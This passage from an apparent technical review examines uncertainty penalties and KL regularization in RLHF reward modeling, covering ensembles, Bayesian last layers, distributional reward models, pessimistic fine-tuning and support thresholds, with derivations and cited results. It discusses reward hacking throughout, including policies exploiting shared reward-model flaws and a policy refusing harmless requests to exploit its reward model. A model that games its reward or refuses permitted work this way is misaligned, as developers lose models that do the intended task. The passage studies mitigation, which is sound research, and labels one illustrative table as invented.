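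Their study remains the main evidence on what ensembles miss. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement therefore grew as the policy moved away from familiar answers, as a warning signal should.

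But the members also shared errors, and they agreed on those. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Policies trained against the ensembles picked up the shared flaws. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and they worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. Shared errors can especially hurt novel answers. If all members overrate a familiar layout, an answer in that layout gets a high score and a low penalty, while an unusual correct answer may get a lower score and a higher penalty.

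*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) explains mathematically when ensembles help. It treats each reward model as an independent draw from one training procedure and optimizes a policy against the average of n of them. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized against r_∞, the average over infinitely many draws, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r_∞ equals the true reward r*, the policy therefore approaches the best achievable true reward. If the training procedure is systematically biased, adding reward models only brings the policy closer to one optimized against the biased average.

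The theorem concerns averaging, but the same reasoning limits disagreement as a signal. A member's expected squared error on an answer splits into two parts:

E[(rₖ − r*)²] = (r_∞ − r*)² + E[(rₖ − r_∞)²]

Disagreement within an ensemble estimates only the second part, the error that varies from seed to seed. An ensemble can also shrink that error, but it gives no information about the error that all seeds share.

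The theorem also offers little protection for rare answers. Its proof bounds the difference in true reward between two policies by a constant times the root-mean-square difference between their reward models, measured over the reference model's answers. As in Huang and colleagues' example, a large mistake on a very rare answer barely changes that average. The constant can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion, so the bound rules out very little when the KL penalty is weak.

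### Does disagreement mark bad answers?

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on labels from a stronger gold model, changing only the random seed. They then plotted the two models' disagreement against the gold model's score, which was their measure of quality. On ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model, the correlation was −0.05, so a straight-line fit would explain about 0.25% of the variation in quality.

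Bukharin and colleagues then trained a policy to find answers on which the two reward models disagreed strongly. The correlation on these answers was −0.70, which explains about half the variation. The first reward model gave similar scores to both sets of answers, so it was overrating many of the bad ones. They conclude that very high disagreement is useful for finding bad answers, but that penalizing disagreement directly during training is "not ideal" because at ordinary levels it may mostly add noise.

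Neither correlation shows how a penalty would affect novel correct answers. On ordinary samples, disagreement could accompany larger scoring errors without correlating with quality, if the errors go in both directions. A penalty would still do little good there, since it would lower the scores of good and bad answers about equally. The correlation of −0.70 comes from answers that the search selected for being bad. The search rewarded a high score from one reward model and a low score from the other, with extra weight on the low score. A correct proof by an unfamiliar method might also make the two reward models disagree, but this kind of search would rarely find one.

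Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these answers to the reward model's training data instead of using a penalty, and label each as worse than an ordinary answer. Reinforcement learning could then run three times as long before reward hacking appeared. Nobody checks the labels by hand, so if the search picks up a novel correct answer, the next reward model learns to reject it.

### A Bayesian last layer

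The second kind of signal needs only one reward model. A frozen network turns each answer into a list of d features, z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. A Bayesian last layer estimates how precisely the comparisons determine those weights. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the uncertainty is

u(x, y) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + c·I

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the weights are pulled toward zero. The formula has the same form as the penalty in pessimistic value iteration. As Hahami and colleagues note, computing it takes one pass through the network plus operations proportional to d². With d = 4,096 features, those operations come to about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a pass through a network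 with billions of weights.

In the cube problem, suppose that one feature represents sound counting and differs by 1 between the two answers in 400 comparisons, while another represents the one-line form of argument and differs by 1 in only four. If the two features vary independently and c = 1, an answer with a value of 1 on only the first feature has an uncertainty of 1/√401, or about 0.05, compared with 1/√5, or about 0.45, for an answer with a value of 1 on only the second. The one-line solution's penalty therefore depends on which of the two features the network mainly uses to represent it.

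The formula contains no labels, so H would stay the same even if every rater's choice were reversed or the reward model made many mistakes. The formula measures how thoroughly the comparisons cover an answer's features, which is a form of familiarity. It tracks error only if the features capture what makes answers good. This may be why *RewardUQ* found that the starting network mattered so much. Methods with a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons than when it was a general-purpose language model.

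### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also output a range of possible scores. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers the first of two answers becomes the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the possible score differences:

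P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) ], where z has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

Training narrows the distributions when their means rank a pair correctly and widens them when the means rank it incorrectly. The method needs one model with two outputs, while the comparison ensemble needed five models.

They don't use σ itself as the uncertainty. Instead they average how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers:

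overlap = √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

In their training runs, this worked better than σ, but it can understate doubt about a single answer. For two distributions with standard deviations of 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are four points apart. An answer with a score far above all the others therefore counts as fairly certain, even if reward hacking produced the score. A very wide distribution can also overlap less with narrow ones than they overlap with each other, so a vague score may look more certain than a typical one.

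When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. The signal therefore responds to aleatoric uncertainty, which here is noise in the labels. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble of five models gave nearly the same uncertainty on all of them. The five shared a pretrained model, which may be why their scores did not spread out as those in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did.

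Higher uncertainty on unfamiliar subjects is not evidence that an evaluator makes more mistakes on them. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Sun and colleagues' model ranked 96.3 percent of reasoning pairs and 96.4 percent of chat pairs correctly. If its uncertainty is also higher on RewardBench's reasoning questions, a penalty would lower the scores of reasoning answers for being unfamiliar, even though the model judges them about as accurately as chat answers.

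A different design predicts the ratings themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network with a small output head to estimate many quantiles of the rating an answer would get, then uses held-out ratings to choose how many adjacent quantiles to join so that their interval contains 90 percent of the ratings. The interval's width is the measure of uncertainty. Scoring takes little more computation than with an ordinary reward model, but the method requires numerical ratings, and calibration uses 20 percent of the training data.

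The 90 percent guarantee holds on average over answers like those held out. If novel correct answers make up 1 percent of those answers, all their ratings could fall outside their intervals and the guarantee would still hold. Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual answers, but it assumes the network has learned nearly the true distribution of ratings, which is least plausible for rare answers. They acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable when training moves the policy far from the calibration data.

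### The error of a feature predictor

The last kind of signal ignores ratings and comparisons altogether. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, take the internal features T that a frozen reward model computes for an answer and train a second network, P, to predict them. The uncertainty is the squared prediction error:

u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

P trains on answers sampled from the language model, so it predicts well on typical answers and badly on unusual ones. Training P requires prompts but no labels. Scoring an answer takes two extra passes, which can run in parallel and together use about as much compute as calculating the reward.

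This signal is designed to measure how unfamiliar an answer is to the language model. The penalty therefore lowers the score of an answer that the language model rarely gives, even if the reward model trained on many similar ones. Labeling a thousand one-line counting arguments would shrink the uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer, but it wouldn't change this signal unless P also trained on them. More accurate prediction doesn't solve the problem either. Yu and colleagues found that larger predictors matched the features more closely but worked less well as a penalty, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers. The method can still reduce reward hacking when the evaluator's mistakes are mostly on unfamiliar answers.

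### What calibration comparisons show

*RewardUQ* compared head ensembles, ensembles of extra weights, dropout and the Bayesian last layer on RewardBench. In two representative models, the predicted chance that one answer would beat another differed from the actual rate by less than 10 percentage points on average. The actual rate fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 1 point on average, although this rose to as much as 4 points in the wider set of tests. Very wide bounds would easily contain the actual rate, so the study also ranked methods by how often they were confidently right rather than confidently wrong. The Bayesian last layer came first in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it after training on one of the three datasets. Larger models brought diminishing gains because they tended to be overconfident.

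Pan and colleagues tested more directly whether uncertainty tracks error. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and measured the mean squared error of the predicted ratings. The baseline kept a random half. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF are collections of rated answers.

| How the half was chosen | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
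|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' intervals | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

All the signals picked out answers with smaller errors, but part of the improvement comes from choosing easier answers. Pan and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation in true ratings that the predictions explain. On UltraFeedback, R² was 0.632 for the ensemble's confident half and 0.563 for the random half, so the unexplained share fell only from 44 to 37 percent. Together with the errors in the table, these figures imply that the true ratings varied about 62 percent less in the confident half than in the random half. The confident half therefore consisted largely of answers with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. If novel answers are more often either excellent or useless, this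 kind of uncertainty signal will be high for them even when the reward model can tell the two apart.

### A check to run before using a penalty

Overall calibration can look good while the signal fails on rare answers, so a developer should test those separately. The developer needs prompts with checkable answers and an evaluator that wasn't trained on them. Correct solutions that the reference model seldom finds have to come from other sources, such as other models or people. The reference model can then rewrite these solutions in its own style, so that the signal doesn't just respond to unusual wording.

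The steps are:

1. Group the solutions by main idea. Call an answer familiar if its idea appears in, say, at least 5 percent of the reference model's samples for that prompt, and rare otherwise.
2. On separate data, fit a curve that turns the evaluator's score into a probability that the answer is correct.
3. Keep answers with similar probabilities, preferably high ones, since those are the answers that compete for selection.
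4. Split them at the median uncertainty, then compare the squared error and the share correct among familiar and rare answers.

The following numbers are invented. They describe 2,000 answers, each of which the evaluator gave a 70 percent chance of being correct.

| Answers | Uncertainty | Number | Mean squared error | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Low | 800 | 0.17 | 80% |
| Familiar | High | 200 | 0.17 | 80% |
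| Rare | Low | 200 | 0.29 | 50% |
| Rare | High | 800 | 0.29 | 50% |

Among familiar answers, uncertainty makes no difference to the share that are correct or to the error, and the same is true among rare ones. The signal looks useful only when the two groups are pooled. Then 74 percent of low-uncertainty answers are correct, with an error of 0.19, compared with 56 percent and 0.27 for high-uncertainty answers. High uncertainty indicates only that an answer is probably rare. Discarding the more uncertain half would raise accuracy from 65 to 74 percent but remove 400 of the 500 rare correct answers.

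Now suppose that 90 percent of the rare answers with low uncertainty were correct, and 40 percent of those with high uncertainty. There would still be 500 correct rare answers, but the same cut would keep 180 of them instead of 100 and raise accuracy to 82 percent. A real penalty is milder than discarding half the answers, but it too works better when uncertainty separates right from wrong among rare answers.

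The share correct is imprecise in cells with few answers. With 200 independent answers and a true rate of 50 percent, its margin of error is about 7 points either way. The real margin is wider because answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so a developer should estimate it by resampling whole prompts. The developer should also repeat the check on samples from the policy during training, because a signal that works on the reference model's answers may stop working once the policy's answers differ from them.

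## Setting the size of the uncertainty penalty

A developer whose uncertainty signal passes this check still has to decide how much to subtract for it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three common rules for an ensemble of K reward models that give an answer the scores R₁ to R_K:

- the mean, R̄
- the minimum, min Rᵢ
- the mean minus λ times the variance, R̄ − λ · s², where s² is the average of (Rᵢ − R̄)²

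Taking the mean of the members' scores applies no uncertainty penalty, so if one member badly overrates an answer, the mean rises too, and training can exploit the error. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, and it has no parameter to tune. But a single member that underrates a novel correct answer is enough to give that answer a low score. The effect of the variance rule depends on λ.

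### Where the familiar answer overtakes

Suppose an ensemble gives a familiar answer a mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a novel answer a mean of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Under the variance rule their scores are:

familiar: 1.0 − 0.04λ

novel: 1.6 − 0.64λ

At λ = 1, both answers score 0.96. At higher values of λ, the familiar answer scores higher, although its expected reward is 0.6 lower. If the means and standard deviations are accurate, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the novel answer has a 77 percent chance of being better.

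The break-even for any such pair is

λ* = (difference in means) / (difference in variances)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the break-even value λ* depends heavily on how precisely the comparisons estimate the novel answer's score. If the standard deviation of that score fell from 0.8 to 0.4, λ* would rise from 1 to 5. Halving a standard deviation usually takes about four times as many relevant comparisons.

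The same calculation shows when a penalty can remove reward hacking without losing the novel answer. Suppose a wrong answer also has a mean of 1.6, but a standard deviation of 1.6. It scores below the familiar answer once λ exceeds 0.24, so any λ between 0.24 and 1 rejects the wrong answer and keeps the novel one. If the wrong answer's standard deviation were 0.8, no λ could separate it from the novel answer.

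A value of λ that works in one project may be far too large in another. If a developer doubles every reward, the differences in means double but the differences in variances quadruple, which halves the break-even λ. Penalizing the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, because the mean and the penalty then change by the same factor.

### The first tests of the three rules

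Coste and colleagues tested the rules in 2023 with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies that started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same comparisons of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters.

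The best-of-N experiments drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Without label noise, the mean, minimum and variance rules all raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over the average single reward model, and none showed reward hacking. With noise, the gain was up to about 75 percent, but the gold score eventually fell with the mean rule. It did not fall with the minimum rule or with the variance rule at λ = 0.5. So when the labels were clean, averaging alone brought much of the benefit without penalizing uncertainty.

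Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (0.01), which barely reduced performance. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to stop the hacking, and the final gold score was much lower.

They also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed about the policy's answers. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean, but only about 20 percent under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy on answers that the members agreed about. The gold score improved, so avoiding the other answers helped on average, but we can't tell from an average whether the policy also gave up some novel correct answers.

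Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ gave similar final scores, and concluded that developers may not need to tune it. They based this on the average gold score for general instructions, so it may not hold on prompts where the familiar answers are wrong.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derived a formula that yields all three rules and suggests a value for λ. Let p be the distribution of rewards that an answer might deserve, given what the evaluator knows. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

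r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The solution takes three steps:

1. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β), then divides by C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] so that the probabilities sum to one.
2. It follows that log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C. The average of this under Q is the KL divergence, −E_Q[r]/β − log C.
3. Multiplying by β and adding E_Q[r] cancels the expected rewards and leaves only −β log C.

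The effective reward is therefore

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and r̃ becomes the minimum. Between these extremes the formula expands into a series:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p, and κ₃ measures how lopsided p is. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution, every term after the variance is zero, which leaves the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

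The variance rule can go wrong when an ensemble's scores are skewed, as they can be in practice. The table compares the rules at λ = 1, which corresponds to β = 0.5. The familiar answer and the first novel answer keep their means and standard deviations from the earlier example. The second novel answer has the same mean and standard deviation as the first novel answer, but its outlying score is high instead of low.

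| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Novel, one low score | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Novel, one high score | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.31 |

All five models give the second novel answer a higher score than any of them gives the familiar one. Yet the variance rule scores the two equally at λ = 1 and ranks the familiar answer higher at any larger λ. The rule penalizes an unusually high score as heavily as an unusually low one. Its result of 0.96 is also below the lowest of the five scores, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over an ensemble's own scores can justify such a value.

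They still recommend the variance rule as a default because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of the later terms in the series, and because one low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. A developer can avoid the variance rule's worst mistakes by never letting a penalized score fall below the lowest score in the ensemble. With that floor, the second novel answer would score 1.2 and win.

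The suggested value λ = 1/(2β) needs more caution. To derive it, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in training for simplicity, but they note that the two need not match. If the adversary's coefficient is cβ instead, then λ = 1/(2cβ), and the derivation does not determine c. With the KL strength of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, c = 1 gives λ = 50. Getting the λ = 0.1 that they used for reinforcement learning would require c = 500.

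The choice between those values largely determines whether a novel answer beats a familiar one. At λ = 50, a novel answer that leads the familiar one by 0.6 loses if its standard deviation is above about 0.23, barely more than the familiar answer's 0.2. At λ = 0.1, it loses only if its standard deviation is above about 2.5. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments to test their value, and they suggest that a hand-tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. The formula is more useful for adjusting λ when the scores change than for choosing its initial value. If all scores double, β must double to produce the same policy, so λ should halve.

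### The same formula with the sign reversed

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises the score:

r̃ = β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

For a normal distribution this equals μ + σ²/(2β). It comes from treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer with reward r is optimal, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over p and updating the reference model by Bayes' rule gives a policy proportional to π_ref · E_p[exp(r/β)]. The exponential gets steeper as r increases, so a chance of a very high reward raises the average more than an equal chance of a very low one lowers it. At β = 0.5, the familiar answer in the running example would score 1.04 and the novel one 2.24.

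If p is accurate, an answer's expected reward is its mean, so a developer who wants to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty should set λ to zero. A positive λ protects against errors in p, particularly means that are too high for the answers that training favors. When p is accurate, a positive λ can lower expected reward, as it does in the running example.

### What happened when λ varied

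Sun and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter policy on one collection of assistant prompts with λ set to 0, 10 and 50. A language model judged how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4o's. With λ = 0, the results were about the same as with an ordinary reward model, where the win rate peaked at 49.1 percent after 640 training steps and then fell. The win rate was highest with λ = 10, peaking at 54.7 percent after 960 steps. With λ = 50, the policy failed to explore and never learned a stable strategy.

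These values can't be compared with those of Coste and colleagues, because the penalty here is on the overlap between reward distributions, which lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 10, an overlap that is higher by 0.1 cancels a one-point lead in score, which corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a rater prefers the answer. At λ = 50, the same difference cancels a five-point lead, which corresponds to a chance of more than 99 percent. A penalty that outweighs such clear preferences leaves the policy little to learn from the reward model, which is consistent with the failure to learn that Sun and colleagues observed.

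With only three values tested, the best penalty size could lie anywhere between 0 and 50. The win rate measures general quality, so it doesn't separate lost novel answers from other kinds of damage. In two sample exchanges, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model refused harmless requests that the penalized policy answered normally. In those cases the penalty made the policy less bland, because refusing had been a way of exploiting the reward model.

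The study also casts some doubt on how widely the 2023 results apply. Sun and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models and used λ = 0.5 for the variance rule. All three rules delayed the peak to 896 steps, but only the minimum improved the best win rate, from 49.1 percent with a single reward model to 50.3 percent. The best win rate was slightly lower with the variance rule (47.8 percent) and the mean (47.0 percent).

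### Penalizing only what the data do not support

A variance penalty lowers nearly every score, including those of answers much like the ones in the training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confines the penalty to answers outside the data. Its reward model keeps the part of the original language model that predicts the next token, and is trained to predict the answers in the comparison data. The method treats a token as unsupported if its predicted probability at that point in the answer is below 1 in 10,000.

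The penalty acts through the value model, a network that estimates the reward a finished answer will get from a partly written version. When the policy writes an unsupported token, the value model learns to predict −15, which is lower than any real reward. Its training target for supported tokens stays the same. There is no λ to set, but the threshold has a similar role. Dai and colleagues found that thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well, while 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million both slowed improvement. The 1 in 1,000 threshold may have ruled out acceptable tokens.

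They proved that an idealized version of the method converges to the highest-scoring policy among those that use only supported tokens, and that it preserves the ranking of supported choices. But this guarantee applies to the reward model's score, which may differ from the true reward.

How the method treats a novel correct answer depends on where its novelty lies. An unusual combination of ordinary steps is safe. For example, an answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰, yet every token in it is supported. A familiar solution with one very surprising word, however, can get the lowest value. A novel answer may also depend on one step that the data make very unlikely, and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* uses such surprising tokens to identify novelty. In the cube problem, the one-line argument would survive if the comparison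 data contained enough similar arguments to make each of its tokens plausible, whether or not raters had preferred those arguments.

To check that the threshold finds unreliable scores, Dai and colleagues compared the policy's answers with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. In three training runs, the reward model's rankings matched a gold model's on 72 to 76 percent of the pairs with supported answers and 58 to 62 percent of those with unsupported ones. So the threshold does mark answers that the reward model scores less accurately. But guessing would match 50 percent of the time, so the reward model's scores still contain some information about which unsupported answers are good, and the method ignores it.

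Its main tests used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of proxy reward model. The gold score kept rising with the new method and ended higher than it did with a KL penalty, the minimum of an ensemble of four or the variance rule. The method also avoided reward hacking farther from the initial model than the KL penalty did.

Dai and colleagues then replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. The table gives each policy's win rate against the initial model, halfway through training and at the end.

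| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Support threshold | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This is good evidence that a targeted penalty can allow more improvement than a general one. It is weaker evidence about novel answers, because a policy can win such comparisons by choosing better among supported answers. Dai and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers. The threshold can't help the policy find the right answer to such a prompt.

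### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model instead of subtracting a penalty afterward. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimize

(average score of the answers best-of-N picks − average score of the reference model's answers) + w · (error in predicting the comparisons)

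At each step, the method draws 64 answers to a prompt and finds the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to shrink that answer's lead over an answer from the reference model. The second term penalizes changes that make the reward model worse at predicting the raters' choices. The weight w, which Xu and colleagues set to 10, takes the place of λ but has the opposite effect, so a larger w means less pessimism.

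PET can correct errors that all the members of an ensemble would share. If the reward model overrates long answers, they will keep winning best-of-N, and PET will keep lowering their scores. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model was biased toward long answers and that the bias almost disappeared after PET.

The same mechanism could hurt a novel correct answer. PET lowers the score of whichever answer wins, right or wrong. Only the raters' comparisons counteract this, and a novel answer may have none to support it, whereas a familiar answer that raters preferred has many. Very rare answers mostly escape direct adjustment, though, because they seldom appear among the 64 samples. An answer that the sampled model gives once in 1,000 tries has about a 6 percent chance of appearing. A rare correct answer may therefore keep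 its score, but so may a rare answer that exploits the reward model.

Xu and colleagues proved that best-of-N with the adjusted reward model does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other reward model, provided that the comparisons cover the answers the other model would choose. Their bound on the shortfall grows with the square of a coverage coefficient and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. When the coefficient is large, offsetting a doubling of it takes about 16 times as many comparisons. The bound gives no guarantee for a novel answer that the comparisons don't cover.

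The most striking result came from training without a KL penalty. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, and a language model judged the summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the policy trained with PET moved far from the reference model and kept its quality. Using both PET and the KL penalty gave a lower win rate than either alone, which suggests that combining them can be too conservative. Xu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty excludes good policies that are far from the data.

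PET's advantage over the usual method was small by this measure. Averaged over two random seeds, the win rate was 41.4 percent for PET without a KL penalty and 40.5 percent for the ordinary reward model with one. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the PET policy's summary 57 percent of the time. On the only other task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, PET raised the average sentiment score from 92.0 to 96.1 out of 100, but the results differed a lot between the two seeds. All the models had about a billion parameters.

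These tests show that a policy can move far from its reference model without its measured quality collapsing, but they can't show whether it found novel correct answers, because neither task has answers that a program could check. A policy could reach a high KL divergence by changing its style, and it could score well on the movie reviews by praising every film in the same words.

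## How the KL penalty treats rare correct answers

Training can discourage a novel answer even when the evaluator is certain about it, because the KL penalty depends only on how often the policy and the reference model give each answer. If raters compared thousands of one-line solutions to counting problems, the uncertainty penalty on such solutions would almost disappear, but the KL penalty would stay the same.

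This charge grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. A policy that always gives one particular answer, to which the reference model assigns probability p, pays β · ln(1/p). With β = 0.1, it pays 0.16 for an answer that the reference model gives one time in five, 0.62 for one time in 500, and 0.92 for one time in 10,000. (Chi-squared regularization, which the next section covers, charges far more for rare answers.)

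### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula. Leaving out the prompt, and writing R(y) for the reward of answer y, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Taking logarithms of the formula gives R(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.
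2. Putting this into the objective E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) cancels π_ref and leaves β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the best policy is the posterior. They use this to explain the penalty's purpose, which is to keep much of the reference model's variety in the policy, as a posterior keeps much of its prior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect.

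Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading also separates two possible faults in a training run: the target π* is wrong, or training fails to reach it. A developer who finds that novel correct answers have disappeared needs to know which fault occurred, because a better optimizer can't fix a target that gives those answers almost no probability. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

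The prior in this formula measures how often the reference model writes an answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Once a reader has checked the one-line argument for the cube problem, its rarity is no reason to doubt it, but the KL penalty still penalizes it for being rare.

### Answers with equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out what the formula implies for variety in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They compare two answers by dividing their probabilities, which removes Z:

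π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. A program that checks answers usually gives every correct one the same reward. If the reference model gives a familiar correct answer with probability 0.20 and a novel one with probability 0.002, the familiar answer stays 100 times as likely at every value of β, however weak the KL penalty is.

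Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref ‖ π) also leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged from π_ref, although people often expect it to protect variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward.

The novel answer still becomes more common in absolute terms. Dymetman proved that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. If the two answers above are the only correct ones, their probabilities rise toward 0.99 and 0.0099. The novel answer becomes five times as common, so M, the share of the policy's output that is novel and correct, goes up.

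On prompts where the familiar answers are all wrong, the formula is much kinder to novelty. If the answer with probability 0.002 is the only correct one, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then at β = 0.1 the best policy gives it 98 percent of the time. Dymetman's formulas also give the β at which the best policy is right 90 percent of the time:

| Reference model's chance of a correct answer | β for 90 percent correct |
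|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06 |

The required β falls slowly as correct answers become rarer. So with a reliable checker and a small β, the target itself loses little accuracy on hard prompts, but it preserves the reference model's preference among correct answers.

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is a little strong for the case where correct solutions earn equal reward. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten correct solutions, so does the best policy. The best policy favors one of them only if the reference model already did.

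### Answers with unequal rewards

When a rare answer earns more than a common one, β determines which of them the policy prefers. The two are equally likely when

β = (R(rare) − R(common)) / (ln π_ref(common) − ln π_ref(rare))

GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while a rare one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The reference model therefore gives the common answer about 6.7 times as often. By the formula, the trained policy should give both answers equally often at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their simulation, it gave the common answer more often at β = 0.15 and the rare one more often at β = 0.10.

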